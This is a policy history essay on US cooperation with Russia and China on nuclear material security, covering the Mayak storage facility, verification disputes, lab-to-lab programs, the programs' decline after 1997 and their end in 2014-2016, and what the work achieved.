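At the new storage facility at Mayak, the Americans wanted to know where the plutonium had come from and whether it was safe. After the Soviet collapse, Russian officials said a shortage of secure storage might slow the dismantling of warheads. GAO reported in 1999 that American agencies could not confirm the shortage. The Pentagon nevertheless agreed in 1992 to spend $15 million on a design and in 1993 to put another $75 million toward construction. The plan was for two buildings with room for 50,000 containers, which could hold as much as 66 metric tons of plutonium and 536 of HEU.

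In 1996 the Pentagon said it would pay no more than half the cost, or about $275 million. Russia budgeted only about $45 million through 1999, and in April 1998 it said it could not contribute much more. The Pentagon then settled for a single building with room for 25,000 containers and agreed to pay up to $413 million, about 90 percent of the cost. The American cost per container had tripled, from $5,500 to about $16,500. Russian officials also wanted a garage, a car wash and a bus station. The Pentagon would not pay for those, but it agreed to a fire station.

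The United States hoped to confirm three things about the plutonium, and by February 1999 it had made uneven progress.

| What the United States wanted to confirm | Where the talks stood |
|---|---|
| The plutonium was of weapons grade | Russia had agreed to measurements |
| It was secure and would not go back into weapons | Negotiators had drafted terms but not concluded them |
| It came from dismantled warheads | Russia offered one relevant measurement and written pledges, but refused others |

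An instrument can test whether plutonium is weapons-grade without revealing its exact mix of isotopes, which a country may want to keep secret. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240, so the instrument can compare its reading with an agreed limit and show only a green or red light. The sensor for the 1987 missile treaty worked on a similar principle. Both sides still have to trust the instrument, since the host may suspect that it secretly records the measurements and the inspector may suspect that the light is rigged.

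It was much harder to show that the plutonium came from warheads. Russia had plenty of plutonium outside its weapons, so it could have filled the store without dismantling any warheads. American negotiators therefore wanted to measure the shape of the pieces, among other things. Russia replied that it would reshape every piece before sending it to Mayak. That would hide the design of the warhead parts but also destroy some of the best evidence that the pieces had come from warheads.

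The Americans asked to take their measurements before the reshaping. The Russians refused, partly because the United States was not paying for any work at the reshaping plant and partly because of what Americans might learn there. The Pentagon had offered to help prepare, pack and transport the plutonium in exchange for access to the plants involved, and estimated that the help would cost $223 million for the first 50 metric tons. That money might have dealt with the first objection, but it would not have made the information less sensitive.

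Digges (2004), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, reported that the amount Russia would store had also been a tightly guarded secret because it would give an idea of the country's strategic nuclear strength. The United States had published its production totals some years earlier, 112 metric tons of plutonium and 550 of uranium, so Russia would not have been the first to release such figures.

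The Americans had also weakened their position by starting to build before they had settled the terms. In January 1996 Minatom's minister and the American defense secretary promised "joint accountability and transparency measures", but talks on what these would be did not begin until October 1997. Congress held back the 1998 money until the two sides had an agreement that included the principle of transparency, but it did not require them to agree on which instrument to use or where. By February 1999 the Pentagon had committed about $165 million. A half-finished store was of little use to anyone, so a threat to stop paying would have been less convincing than at the start. If the Americans had insisted on the measurements first, they could have withdrawn before spending much, though Russia might then have had nowhere better to put the plutonium.

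The two governments did better with the sale of Russian weapons uranium, for which they negotiated a series of access and monitoring measures, according to GAO. The United States received 1,487 metric tons of low-enriched uranium from 1995 through 1998. Russia was selling the uranium over many years, so it had a reason to keep its customer satisfied. At Mayak, by contrast, the American construction money would stop once the storage facility was finished, and Russia would still have the building.

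Bellona described the store as a ten-year, $400 million project for 50 metric tons of plutonium, around 40 percent of Russia's weapons-grade stock. It began accepting material on July 11, 2006. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), a website that follows the Russian arsenal, said it was unclear whether the governments had reached an agreement or Washington had decided that secure storage was more important. NNSA (2008), the agency that runs the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work, said the store held material from dismantled weapons. That statement may have been based on measurements or only on Russia's word.

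If Washington did give up, it lost evidence about disarmament but kept most of the protection against theft, because a fortified building makes plutonium harder to steal whether or not the plutonium was ever in a warhead.

### Locks for a rival's warheads

Some kinds of security equipment require much less contact than others. The Russian Defense Ministry could install American fencing without telling the Americans where. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) argues that such differences help explain why the United States has shared some nuclear safety and security technology with its rivals and withheld the rest.

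He argues that countries can share simple devices with little contact, because a description may be enough for a competent engineer. Complex devices also depend on tacit knowledge, which engineers pick up by working together and find hard to write down. Sharing it requires close technical work, during which either side may accidentally reveal a secret. Scientists need to trust each other before they will take that risk, and that trust usually comes from earlier cooperation.

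A permissive action link, for example, is a lock that keeps a thief or rogue officer from detonating a warhead without the right code. The early ones were little more than combination locks, and a foreign engineer who had heard of the idea could work out a version. Designers later built the locks deep into the warhead to make them harder to bypass, and an engineer cannot fit one of these later locks without knowing how the warhead fires. A country that asks for detailed help may therefore expose its warhead design, and the country that helps may expose its own design and clues to defeating its locks.

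Ding compares four cases. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic technology with the Soviet Union, including the idea of permissive action links. From 1994 it shared more complex technology with Russia, whose weapons scientists already knew their American counterparts. It withheld complex technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan in the years after its 1998 nuclear tests. Chinese and Pakistani scientists did not have the same close working relationship with the Americans.

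The United States helped the Soviet Union even though the two had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, so hostility alone cannot explain why it later refused to help China and Pakistan. But four cases are too few to separate the effect of trust between scientists from that of politics. American scientists could work closely with Russians in the 1990s partly because Washington had decided that Russian nuclear security was worth paying for.

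The security work in Russia offers some support for Ding's view. A 1999 review by the National Research Council, which Talmadge cites, found considerable progress in physical protection but little in the primitive accounting systems at almost all sites. Fences are much the same anywhere, but a new accounting system requires people to measure the material and change how they handle it every day, which is difficult to arrange without entering the site. It would also produce the stock figures that Russia wanted to hide, so secrecy may explain as much of the difference as complexity does.

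### The Chinese laboratories

China asked for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, long before Ding's Chinese case begins. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit the Lop Nur nuclear test site. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Agnew's hosts asked for help with the locks. The request suggested that China's own locks were poor or missing, so it was a kind of vulnerability disclosure. The Energy Department refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. Because the department gave a legal reason, the refusal is little evidence of whether complexity was the obstacle.

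Agnew took home rock samples from the test site with his hosts' permission, and Los Alamos analyzed them. Five more Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990, and the Chinese knew that three of them were associated with intelligence analysis. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought that Russia might have helped China with the locks.

That year they also told the Energy Department that China seemed to rely more on careful handling of its warheads than on safe design. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the high explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. Charles Curtis, who had just approved the security work in Russia, supported a similar program with China, and the State Department approved it in July.

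In October Hecker spent several days with China's weapons designers in Mianyang and found them candid, even about the Tiananmen Square protests. He did not know they were carrying out a nuclear test at Lop Nur that week.

Washington never gave this program as much freedom as the Russian one. Officials from six agencies and offices oversaw it, and the State Department limited it to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. Hecker writes that most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to the Pakistani and North Korean weapons programs. As the work spread to Chinese civilian institutes, Los Alamos lost its close ties with China's weapons designers. The program's most important result was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, which showed Chinese officials how to combine different technologies to protect and account for nuclear material.

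The program collapsed within a year. A congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox had been investigating the transfer of American missile and space technology to China, and in October 1998 it extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. An informant had approached the CIA in 1995 with evidence that China had details of the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead, and the committee concluded that China had stolen warhead designs. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) reports that the committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory program to gather intelligence. American agencies then discouraged contact, and China cut ties with the laboratories.

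A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, though it had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The joint projects are an unlikely source of the leak, because they began in 1997, two years after the informant came forward. Earlier visits could have been a source, since Chinese weapons scientists had been coming to Los Alamos since the 1980s. Hecker says nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. He ran the laboratory until 1997 and had promoted the program, so he has a stake in the question, but the Jeremiah panel also saw possible value in the contacts and wanted the government to assess them separately.

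The Chinese case fits Ding's theory but shows how hard the theory is to test. The scientists hoped that work on less sensitive subjects would build enough trust to discuss warhead safety, but fear of spying restricted the program so tightly that they never got that far. It is therefore hard to tell whether the United States withheld the technology because trust was missing or because the same fear would have ruled out sharing it anyway.

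China also had more to learn than Russia did. It had carried out about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States. Russian weapons designers were the Americans' peers, but a careless remark by an American might have saved a Chinese designer years of work.

In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who ran weapons research and manufacturing, first required a letter from the Energy Department saying that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of NNSA, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal", but not "beneficial". The wording mattered in China because much of the public had believed the Cox report. Some leading Chinese weapons scientists felt that even their friends and relatives now thought they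 had stolen their designs.

The weapons laboratories never resumed their program, but American laboratories worked with civilian institutes again. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, they helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker does not know how much of what the civilian institutes learned reached the weapons complex.

Later contacts avoided the problem of secret technology by not dealing with the devices themselves. From 2014 to 2020, Brandt, Hecker and their Stanford colleagues worked with Chinese experts to study possible terrorist attacks and what a security system would need to do, and left each country to find its own equipment. The COVID-19 pandemic stopped those meetings. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026). In July 2026, Chinese and American experts met unofficially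 near Beijing, at a nuclear security center that their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

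## Why the openness shrank

The American budget for MPC&A rose from more than $40 million in fiscal year 1995 to almost $115 million in 1997, according to Talmadge. The laboratories' first small projects had attracted little attention, but a program of this size mattered to many more officials in both capitals, and they took control of it from the scientists between 1997 and 1999. Cooperation later recovered for a few years, but Russia ended part of it in 2013 and most of the rest in December 2014.

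### Washington takes control

At first the Energy Department tried to combine large budgets with the laboratories' methods. It brought laboratory staff to Washington to help run the program and regularly consulted a committee of senior laboratory experts. American and Russian scientists also met in a joint working group to discuss problems. In early 1997 several officials who had protected this arrangement left the government. A group of mid-level officials then merged the lab-to-lab program with the formal one and put themselves in charge.

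Their complaints about the laboratories were partly justified. Scientists had chosen sites and buildings without an overall order of priority, and the results varied with the people involved. Some projects had little to do with security and mainly built goodwill, while others promoted a particular laboratory's products. The department was also legally responsible for the money. Leonard Spector, a former senior official there, told Talmadge, "You can't just rely on individuals once a program becomes this large."

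In 1998 the department issued guidelines for all its security work in Russia. GAO reported that the guidelines set out the improvements each site needed, based on an assessment of the threats there, and aimed to stop theft by single employees or small groups of criminals. A new review team checked every project against them.

Common standards made sense for a program with dozens of sites, but the department wrote them without asking anyone in Russia. It applied them to projects already under way, freezing or canceling some. That damaged the standing of the Russian scientists who had persuaded their government to accept those projects.

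Officials from headquarters also began negotiating directly with Minatom and accompanied the scientists on their trips. In the joint working group, the department now rewarded Americans for criticizing their Russian counterparts. A laboratory that objected to the new rules could lose its projects to another. Hecker said it took about two years for the laboratories to go "from being the brains of the program to being the hands". Many American scientists left, and each departure could set back relations with the Russians by months or years.

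### The FSB grows stronger

Russian officials were tightening their own control during the same years. By late 1995 the FSB had begun to restrict what nuclear sites could negotiate, but Mikhailov had often won it over. In 1998 he resigned as minister amid accusations of corruption, and Vladimir Putin became head of the FSB. More former FSB officials then took senior posts in Minatom, some in offices that oversaw the American work. They tended to deny that Russia had any problem securing its nuclear material, much as the formal negotiators had in 1992.

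The changes in Washington made the FSB harder to satisfy. The scientists had included FSB officers in early, informal talks, but those officers had no part in planning the new formal negotiations. The FSB also distrusted American officials more than it did American scientists. The Foreign Ministry had become another obstacle under Yevgeny Primakov, a former intelligence official who became minister in 1996. Americans who had visited Russian sites many times now faced intrusive vetting and a six-week wait for a visa.

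Meanwhile, Russian media reported alleged American spying at the sites, and the security services warned that foreign agents were using scientific cooperation as a cover. Talmadge thinks these accusations gave the FSB a pretext for restricting travel. The fear had some basis, since Hecker had openly argued for the early visits as a chance to learn about the Soviet weapons program, but that interest was far less than the spying campaign the FSB described.

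### The prosecution of Alexander Nikitin

Russians who spoke about nuclear dangers without permission took a much greater risk than the Americans did. Alexander Nikitin, a naval engineer and former navy captain, helped the Norwegian group Bellona write a report on radioactive contamination from Russia's Northern Fleet. According to Human Rights Watch (1998), Bellona had worked openly in Murmansk until the FSB raided its office there on October 5, 1995. The FSB questioned more than sixty people about the report. On February 6, 1996, it arrested Nikitin in St. Petersburg and charged him with treason in the form of espionage.

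Nikitin spent ten months in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whistle-Blower's Acquittal Upheld*. The FSB issued eight successive indictments against him, according to Amnesty International's *Supreme Court dismisses Prosecutor General's appeal against acquittal of Aleksandr Nikitin*. A St. Petersburg court acquitted him in December 1999, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2000. Prosecutors' last appeal failed on September 13, 2000, as Dabelko recounts in an article for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute.

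The Supreme Court found that the report's information on submarine accidents and naval reactors "cannot be recognised as containing state secrets" (translation published by Bellona). The court also criticized the FSB and the prosecutors for using secret regulations and applying laws retroactively, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's nuclear whistleblower lands back in court*. Nikitin's lawyer called him the first person in Russian history to be acquitted of treason. Nikitin told Bellona that the threat to Russia came from the nuclear hazards, not from information about them.

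While the FSB pursued Nikitin, the navy was giving the Americans much more sensitive information. In February 1996, the month of his arrest, Russian and American scientists signed a protocol for security work at naval sites, and the work began that May. Nikitin's disclosures were public and unauthorized, unlike the navy's, so the FSB was not objecting simply to foreigners learning about the fleet's nuclear problems.

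The case also began more than two years before Putin took over the FSB, so the pressure did not start with him. Russian laboratory directors must have noticed the case. Although it ended in an acquittal, nearly five years of prosecution gave them a strong reason not to interpret the secrecy laws generously.

### The refusal of 1999

The biggest loss of this period was at the four warhead assembly plants. The Energy Department's new review team rejected the written agreement to rely on assurances there and insisted on physical access. Many in the department also read the inspector general's 1999 audit as criticism of spending at sites Americans could not visit, even though the audit listed alternatives.

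In October 1999 the two governments signed another agreement, negotiated over the summer, that expressly accepted assurances at sites where Russian law barred Americans. The department did not follow the agreement and refused to sign new contracts at the assembly plants or at the two design laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, unless Russia granted more access. Russia did not, and the department started no work at the plants.

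Some department officials had good reason to worry about paying for equipment they might never see. But they were asking for access that the Russian negotiators could not legally grant, and that the United States had twice agreed to do without. According to Talmadge, the American refusal to go ahead without it seemed to confirm the FSB's suspicion that the cooperation had always been a cover for spying. A suspicious officer might ask why Americans who only wanted to protect plutonium would rather leave it unprotected than stay outside the building.

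The Russian scientists who might have argued the American case had less reason to. They complained that they now took orders from managers with little expertise in nuclear security. Jack Caravelli, who led the program from 1999 to 2002, said the United States ran it for its own national interest, "not because we like the Russians".

Funding kept increasing, to more than $170 million in fiscal year 2001. That year GAO reported that the department was improving security for 192 metric tons of material, while Russian concern about secrets was delaying work on several hundred more. In 2003 GAO saw "little reason to believe this situation will change in the near future".

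### Talmadge's argument and the navy

Talmadge attributes the slowdown to both governments shifting too much control to officials after 1997. In her view, cooperation works best when officials set the goals, find the money and provide political protection, while scientists plan and carry out the projects. She rejects the common explanation that governments do the easy work first and stall when only the hard work is left, because the laboratories had started at some of the hardest sites, and in the late 1990s progress slowed at the easy ones too.

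Talmadge uses the Russian navy as a comparison. The naval program began at about the same time as the rest and faced the same FSB, but its original scientists stayed in charge. By January 2001 it had started work at every naval site that held fissile material and, by her count, at 41 of 42 sites with naval warheads.

Several things protected the naval program. It received less than 10 percent of the nearly half a billion dollars that the United States spent on nuclear material security from 1996 to 1999, so officials had little reason to fight over it. The Russians would take part only if the American team and the Energy Department manager stayed the same. In Washington, a powerful senator's staff defended the lead laboratory, which was in the senator's state. In Moscow, Admiral Nikolai Yurasov of the Defense Ministry dealt with military opponents and eased tensions with the FSB.

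The comparison is strong evidence that worsening relations alone did not cause the decline, since they affected the navy and Minatom alike. It is weaker evidence about which government's officials held back the work at Minatom's sites, because the naval program succeeded without heavy control from either Washington or Moscow.

The two programs also required different access. The Americans did not need to enter the bunkers at naval warhead sites, but at the assembly plants the Energy Department demanded access to buildings that held warhead components. The navy might have been just as unhelpful if the Americans had insisted on opening the bunkers.

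Talmadge also cites the gap in access between the weapons complex and the naval fuel sites in January 2001. Many of the closed buildings had never been open, so the gap shows that access differed between the programs but not that it had declined.

### Two presidents intervene

In an article published in March 2005, Talmadge estimated that after 13 years of work the two countries had adequately secured less than half of the vulnerable material in the former Soviet Union, and that the rest would take another 13 years at the same pace. But George W. Bush and Putin had met in Bratislava the month before and agreed to speed up the work.

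Progress was faster after that. GAO reported that by early 2007 the Energy Department and Russia had a joint plan to complete the remaining work at 20 sites by 2008. The two American departments also planned to help secure 35 more warhead sites by the end of 2008, and they finished their planned upgrades on time. The totals for nuclear material overstated the progress, because the Energy Department counted a building as "secured" even when it still planned major improvements there.

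This revival fits only part of Talmadge's argument. She had written that support from senior leaders was crucial, and two presidents had now provided it. But she had also warned against relying on formal talks between governments, and this acceleration came from the top. The Russian state was also much stronger than in the early 1990s, and a former head of the FSB was running it. A strong president could either support the officials who had been blocking the work or overrule them.

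Even so, the presidents did not open the most sensitive places. In 2010 Russia still excluded major facilities in three closed cities that had produced material for nuclear weapons. That December, more than three years before Russia seized Crimea, GAO called the future of the work unclear because of "questionable high-level Russian political commitment". It also doubted that Russia would be ready to maintain its security systems alone by January 2013, the deadline in American law. Congress extended it to January 2018.

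### How the agreements ended

| Date | What ended or stopped | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Work with the Russian Defense Ministry | Russia |
| April and May 2014 | Joint projects in nuclear energy and science | United States |
| December 2014 | Most security work with Rosatom | Russia |
| December 2014 | New money for nuclear security work in Russia | U.S. Congress |
| October 2016 | Agreements on plutonium disposal, energy research and reactor conversion | Russia |
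| October 2025 | Formal participation in the plutonium agreement | Russia |

The CTR agreement, which gave American staff legal protection in Russia, was due to expire in mid-2013. Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian major general, writes in *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* that Russia decided in October 2012 not to extend the agreement. He says Moscow instead offered an equal partnership and suggested that the two countries use their experience to help others with nuclear security problems.

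In June 2013 the two governments agreed to a much narrower arrangement. The U.S. Energy Department could continue working with Rosatom under a protocol to an older multilateral agreement on nuclear cleanup, but work with the Russian Defense Ministry stopped. Many of the projects with Rosatom were due to continue through 2018 (Reif 2015, *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends*).

Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 disrupted that plan. At a meeting in Moscow in December, Russian officials told the Americans that their access to Rosatom's facilities was ending. Sergei Kirienko, the head of Rosatom, had already told Washington that he envisioned no new projects in Russia in 2015. The American-funded upgrades at eight Rosatom sites would remain unfinished, and joint work to maintain earlier upgrades would end. The United States would no longer pay for radiation detectors at Russian ports, airports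 and border crossings.

Some of the abandoned work was small and practical. GAO reported in 2020 that one site had been about to spend $1 million moving its guards' building so that the guards could respond faster. The same site was due to get $300,000 of new software for its alarm station and other security systems. The Energy Department had set aside the money, but Russia ended the cooperation before signing the contracts.

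That same month, Congress provided none of the $92.3 million the Energy Department had requested for work in Russia in fiscal year 2015. Lawmakers also barred CTR work in Russia after that year unless a new law authorized it, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics*. They left earlier, unspent money in place, which could in theory have paid for a restart. Reif told Roll Call that the end had looked likely for some time, and that Congress took the money because it had other priorities. So even if Rosatom had wanted to continue, the Americans would have had much less to offer.

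In October 2016 Russia stopped several other forms of nuclear cooperation. On October 3 Putin suspended an agreement from 2000 that required each country to eliminate 34 metric tons of weapons plutonium. Reif's *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* quotes the decree as citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States. The dispute was largely about Washington's decision to change its disposal method without waiting for Russia's approval.

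That month the Russian government also suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear and energy research and terminated one on converting research reactors to use low-enriched uranium. IPFM's *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* notes that the reactor decision only formalized what had happened in 2014. Russia suspended the 2013 agreement instead of canceling it so that it could resume the work if relations improved.

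### The position in 2025 and 2026

Russia formally withdrew from the plutonium agreement in October 2025, but this changed less legally than it seemed to. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) explains that the agreement had never entered into force, because Russia had not officially published its ratification law. In his 2016 decree, Putin also promised that Russia would not use the plutonium covered by the agreement for weapons or any other military purpose, and that promise appears to still apply. It probably restricts Russia little, since the country has plenty of other weapons plutonium.

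Some contact continued after the break of 2014. American officials said in early 2015 that they would keep helping to bring Russian-made HEU back from other countries, working at some sites outside Rosatom, and exchanging ideas on how to transport nuclear material safely. In 2020 GAO reported that the Energy Department had since advised Russia's civilian nuclear regulator on 11 regulations. The department did not count this as aid, because the two sides shared the costs and both benefited.

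But few Americans had visited Russian nuclear material sites since 2014, and Russia refused GAO's request to interview its officials. American law still barred most spending on nuclear security in Russia unless the energy secretary granted a waiver. Any future cooperation would "primarily involve training and information sharing", according to the GAO report quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020).

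Commercial ties have lasted longer. In October 2026 Alexey Likhachev, who now heads Rosatom, told a Russian state news agency that nuclear cooperation with the United States "has not been interrupted" and that the two sides were discussing new topics, without guarantees (Sputnik, *Rosatom Discussing Cooperation in Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy With US*, 2026). The next month he said that sales of nuclear fuel products to the United States were continuing at about their previous level under individual American waivers, although a complete import ban is due in 2028 (Sputnik, *俄国家原子能公司：美国若无俄合作难以大幅扩大核电规模*, 2026).

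Putin's envoy has also described talks about small nuclear power plants for data centers, according to *Trump's Russian diesel deal opens the door to nuclear-powered data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026). The topics made public are fuel and power plants, and Russia can sell either without showing Americans where its fissile material is poorly guarded.

### Money and pride

Dvorkin links the 2012 refusal to Russia's "years of plenty", when its leaders were talking about a larger role in the world and an independent policy. A state that can pay for its own security improvements has less reason to show a rival its weaknesses. In February 2015, an Energy Department spokesman said that Russia would pay for the security work the department had planned to do.

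But Russia's growing wealth only loosely explains the timing. Russia was still poor when the work at the weapons complex broke down. During George W. Bush's first term, some Republicans were arguing that Russia could afford to dismantle its own weapons, yet in 2005 Russia agreed to speed up the American-funded work. More money made it easier for Russia to refuse help, but it did not determine when Russia would refuse. A government that can pay for the work may also still not do so, and the specialists GAO interviewed for its 2020 report doubted that Russian spending had fully replaced the American money.

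Resentment may explain why Russia chose to refuse once it was free to. Dvorkin says most Russians were satisfied with the help, but some senior officials complained about waste and called American access to secrets at military sites "unacceptable and even humiliating". Pavlovskii's remark about welfare shows that the resentment was older, but by 2012 Russia could afford to act on it.

Equality might not have satisfied everyone, though. Dvorkin points out that Russian officials made similar complaints about American monitoring at the Votkinsk missile plant, even though the 1991 arms control treaty gave both countries monitoring rights. He adds that no one in the United States seemed to feel humiliated.

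### Control and the fear of spies

Restored state control explains why openness shrank in the late 1990s better than it explains what followed. While the state was weak, Mikhailov could approve projects almost alone. After the FSB and the Foreign Ministry recovered, more people could block them. But stronger control mainly changed who decided on access, and it also let Putin's government expand access to warhead sites in 2003 and speed up the work in 2005.

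Fear of espionage alone also cannot explain why cooperation declined, because Russian negotiators already suspected American motives in 1992, when cooperation had barely begun. By the time it declined several years later, the FSB had more power to act on that fear. The fear better explains which sites stayed closed through all the reversals, since those were mostly places where a visitor could learn about warheads.

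Talmadge's case against American officials is convincing for 1997 to 1999, when the Energy Department had a written agreement to work at the four assembly plants and chose not to use it. As a result, we can't know whether the FSB would have allowed the work in the end.

The later history fits her emphasis on scientists less well. The navy, her model of success, was part of the Defense Ministry, and the 2013 arrangement ended American work with that ministry but let work with Rosatom continue. The planned upgrades at warhead sites were already complete, so the ministry had less to lose than Rosatom. Still, good relations between scientists did not keep the program going once political leaders no longer wanted it.

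Dvorkin describes a different problem with Russia's bureaucracy, which was that several ministries shared responsibility for the same disarmament projects. Each had its own rules, and the Americans had to wait for separate approvals. A proposal to put a single body in charge of each project failed because no ministry wanted to lose a source of money. In Ukraine, by contrast, one deputy defense minister handled everything from customs inspections to contractors, and Dvorkin says the work there was almost flawless.

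His evidence is partly the deputy minister's own account, and destroying missiles is different from protecting material in a secret plant. But the example suggests that the number of people who can block a project may matter more than whether they are scientists or officials. Few people could block the laboratories' early work, the naval program or, for a while, the work that two presidents had personally ordered.

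### Rosatom's explanation and the break over Ukraine

Rosatom blamed the Americans for the end of cooperation. In a January 2015 statement, it said nuclear cooperation "cannot and should not depend" on changes in politics, and that it was ready to resume work together on the basis of equality and mutual respect. According to World Nuclear News' *Russia urges continued cooperation with USA*, Rosatom had said that Washington suspended several joint civil nuclear projects in April 2014 and a ten-month-old cooperation program in May.

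Those dates support Rosatom's account. The Americans acted about eight months before the December meeting. Among other things, they canceled visits in which scientists from both countries were to discuss nuclear security and safety, and suspended a joint working group on nuclear energy and security that Rosatom had found "very efficient". Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Russia puts positive spin on nuclear security cooperation*, thought neither government should have cut off any of this work.

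But Rosatom's explanation covers only part of what happened. Washington had suspended mainly nuclear energy and science, whereas Moscow ended most of the work that protected fissile material from theft. Rosatom emphasized that Russia had taken back 2,136 kilograms of HEU fuel from other countries since 2002. Those returns were valuable, but they did not help secure the eight Russian sites with unfinished upgrades. If nuclear cooperation should not depend on politics, Rosatom had no more reason to stop the security work than Washington had to suspend the science.

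GAO attributes Russia's decision in December 2014 to American sanctions over Ukraine. The sanctions probably explain the timing, but the Defense Ministry had left the program the year before. The work with Rosatom was also shrinking as planned, because the Americans intended to hand over full responsibility for the security systems by January 2018. Without the crisis over Ukraine, the two countries would probably have worked together for about three more years, and Americans might have kept visiting some of the sites after the funding ended.

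## What each side gained and what it cost

By December 2014 the United States had paid to destroy hundreds of missiles and to improve security at more than 130 Russian nuclear sites. Only the security work depended on Russia revealing its weaknesses, and it accounted for the smaller part of the spending. GAO reported that Congress had authorized about $9 billion for nuclear nonproliferation work at the Defense and Energy Departments through fiscal year 2006. By then the departments had spent about $2.2 billion to secure nuclear material and warheads.

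### Final totals

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the last count of the Pentagon's share of the work, as of May 31, 2013. The count covers the whole former Soviet Union, not just Russia.

| Arms reduction | Done by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles destroyed | 926 | 1,288 |
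| Missile silos eliminated | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers destroyed | 197 | 359 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers eliminated | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles destroyed | 906 | 906 |

The Pentagon also improved security at 24 warhead storage sites and paid for 616 train shipments of warheads. The Energy Department did more of the security work. By December 2010, according to GAO, it had upgraded 73 warhead sites, bringing the two departments' total to 97. It had also upgraded 37 nuclear material sites, where it had improved 195 of the 214 buildings it planned to.

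These counts leave out places that Russia kept closed, including two warhead plants where Rosatom rejected even American proposals for less intrusive access.

Estimates of the total cost depend on what they include. The Congressional Research Service counted more than $13 billion in appropriations for the work of all three American departments in the former Soviet states between fiscal year 1992 and early 2012. Dvorkin gives $8.79 billion for Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus from 1991 to 2012, which is probably the Pentagon's share. About $5 billion went to Russia, according to *Nuclear Disarmament Program's End Draws Near* in The Moscow Times.

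### Weapons that a treaty already covered

The START arms control treaty of July 1991 already obliged Moscow to give up many of its strategic weapons, with or without American money. Harahan explains that Washington offered aid partly to help the four former Soviet states with strategic weapons meet their START obligations.

Dvorkin says the charge that the program disarmed Russia is groundless, because Russia scrapped only missiles near the end of their extended service lives. If he is right, both Russia's loss and the United States' gain were smaller than the table suggests.

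The aid probably made dismantlement faster and safer, and Dvorkin thinks it was crucial while the former Soviet states were short of money. But Russia could eventually do the work alone. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) notes that in 2013 Russia took over the cost of destroying its missiles, bombers and chemical weapons. At that point the program was still 362 intercontinental missiles short of its target.

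Dismantlement also exposed less weakness than security work, which showed the Americans how a thief might get into a nuclear site. START already gave the two countries rights to monitor each other, and asking for help cutting up old missiles revealed little except that Russia lacked money.

### Why the absence of a stolen bomb proves little

Hecker concludes that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. He judges that there was "only minimal loss of nuclear material" and that nobody stole, sold or diverted a nuclear weapon. He may well be right, but that does not show that the programs were the reason. Nunn and Lugar themselves wrote in the foreword to Harahan's history that it is "impossible to determine what tragedies may have been avoided".

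Thefts of enough nuclear material for a bomb are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of such a theft was 2 percent without the programs and 1 percent with them. Russia would then have had a 67 percent chance of going 20 years without a theft if nobody had helped, and an 82 percent chance with the help. Halving the yearly risk would be a great achievement, but the most likely outcome would be no theft either way.

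The record may also be incomplete. The National Academies' *Responding to the Threat of Nuclear Terrorism* found no basis for judging how many thefts had succeeded unnoticed. In December 2004 the CIA's director, Porter Goss, told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed undetected smuggling had occurred, as Lee (2006) reports in *Reappraising Nuclear Security Strategy*.

Lee was encouraged that nobody had reported seizing HEU or plutonium since the mid-1990s. But Budjeryn and colleagues list seizures of weapons-grade material in 2003, 2006, 2010 and 2011. Those cases do not prove that the new systems failed, because a smuggler caught in 2006 may have been carrying material that left its site years before anyone installed a detector there.

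Russian officials told visiting American experts of 23 attempted thefts before 1996 and three from then until 2003. The National Academies thought better security "may have contributed" to the decline. But by the Russian account, the FSB stopped all three later attempts in or near the facility. Russia had an interest in praising its security service, and new alarms may have helped the officers. Even so, the FSB's growing control over the closed cities, which frustrated the Americans, may have prevented some thefts.

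The Russian economy also recovered, growing by about 6.5 percent a year after 1998. By 2002, the average worker at a nuclear research site earned $209 a month, compared with a national average of about $146. Employers usually paid on time again. In 1996, the director of Chelyabinsk-70 had killed himself after the laboratory had been unable to pay its staff for more than five months. Lee argues that better wages reduced the temptation to steal.

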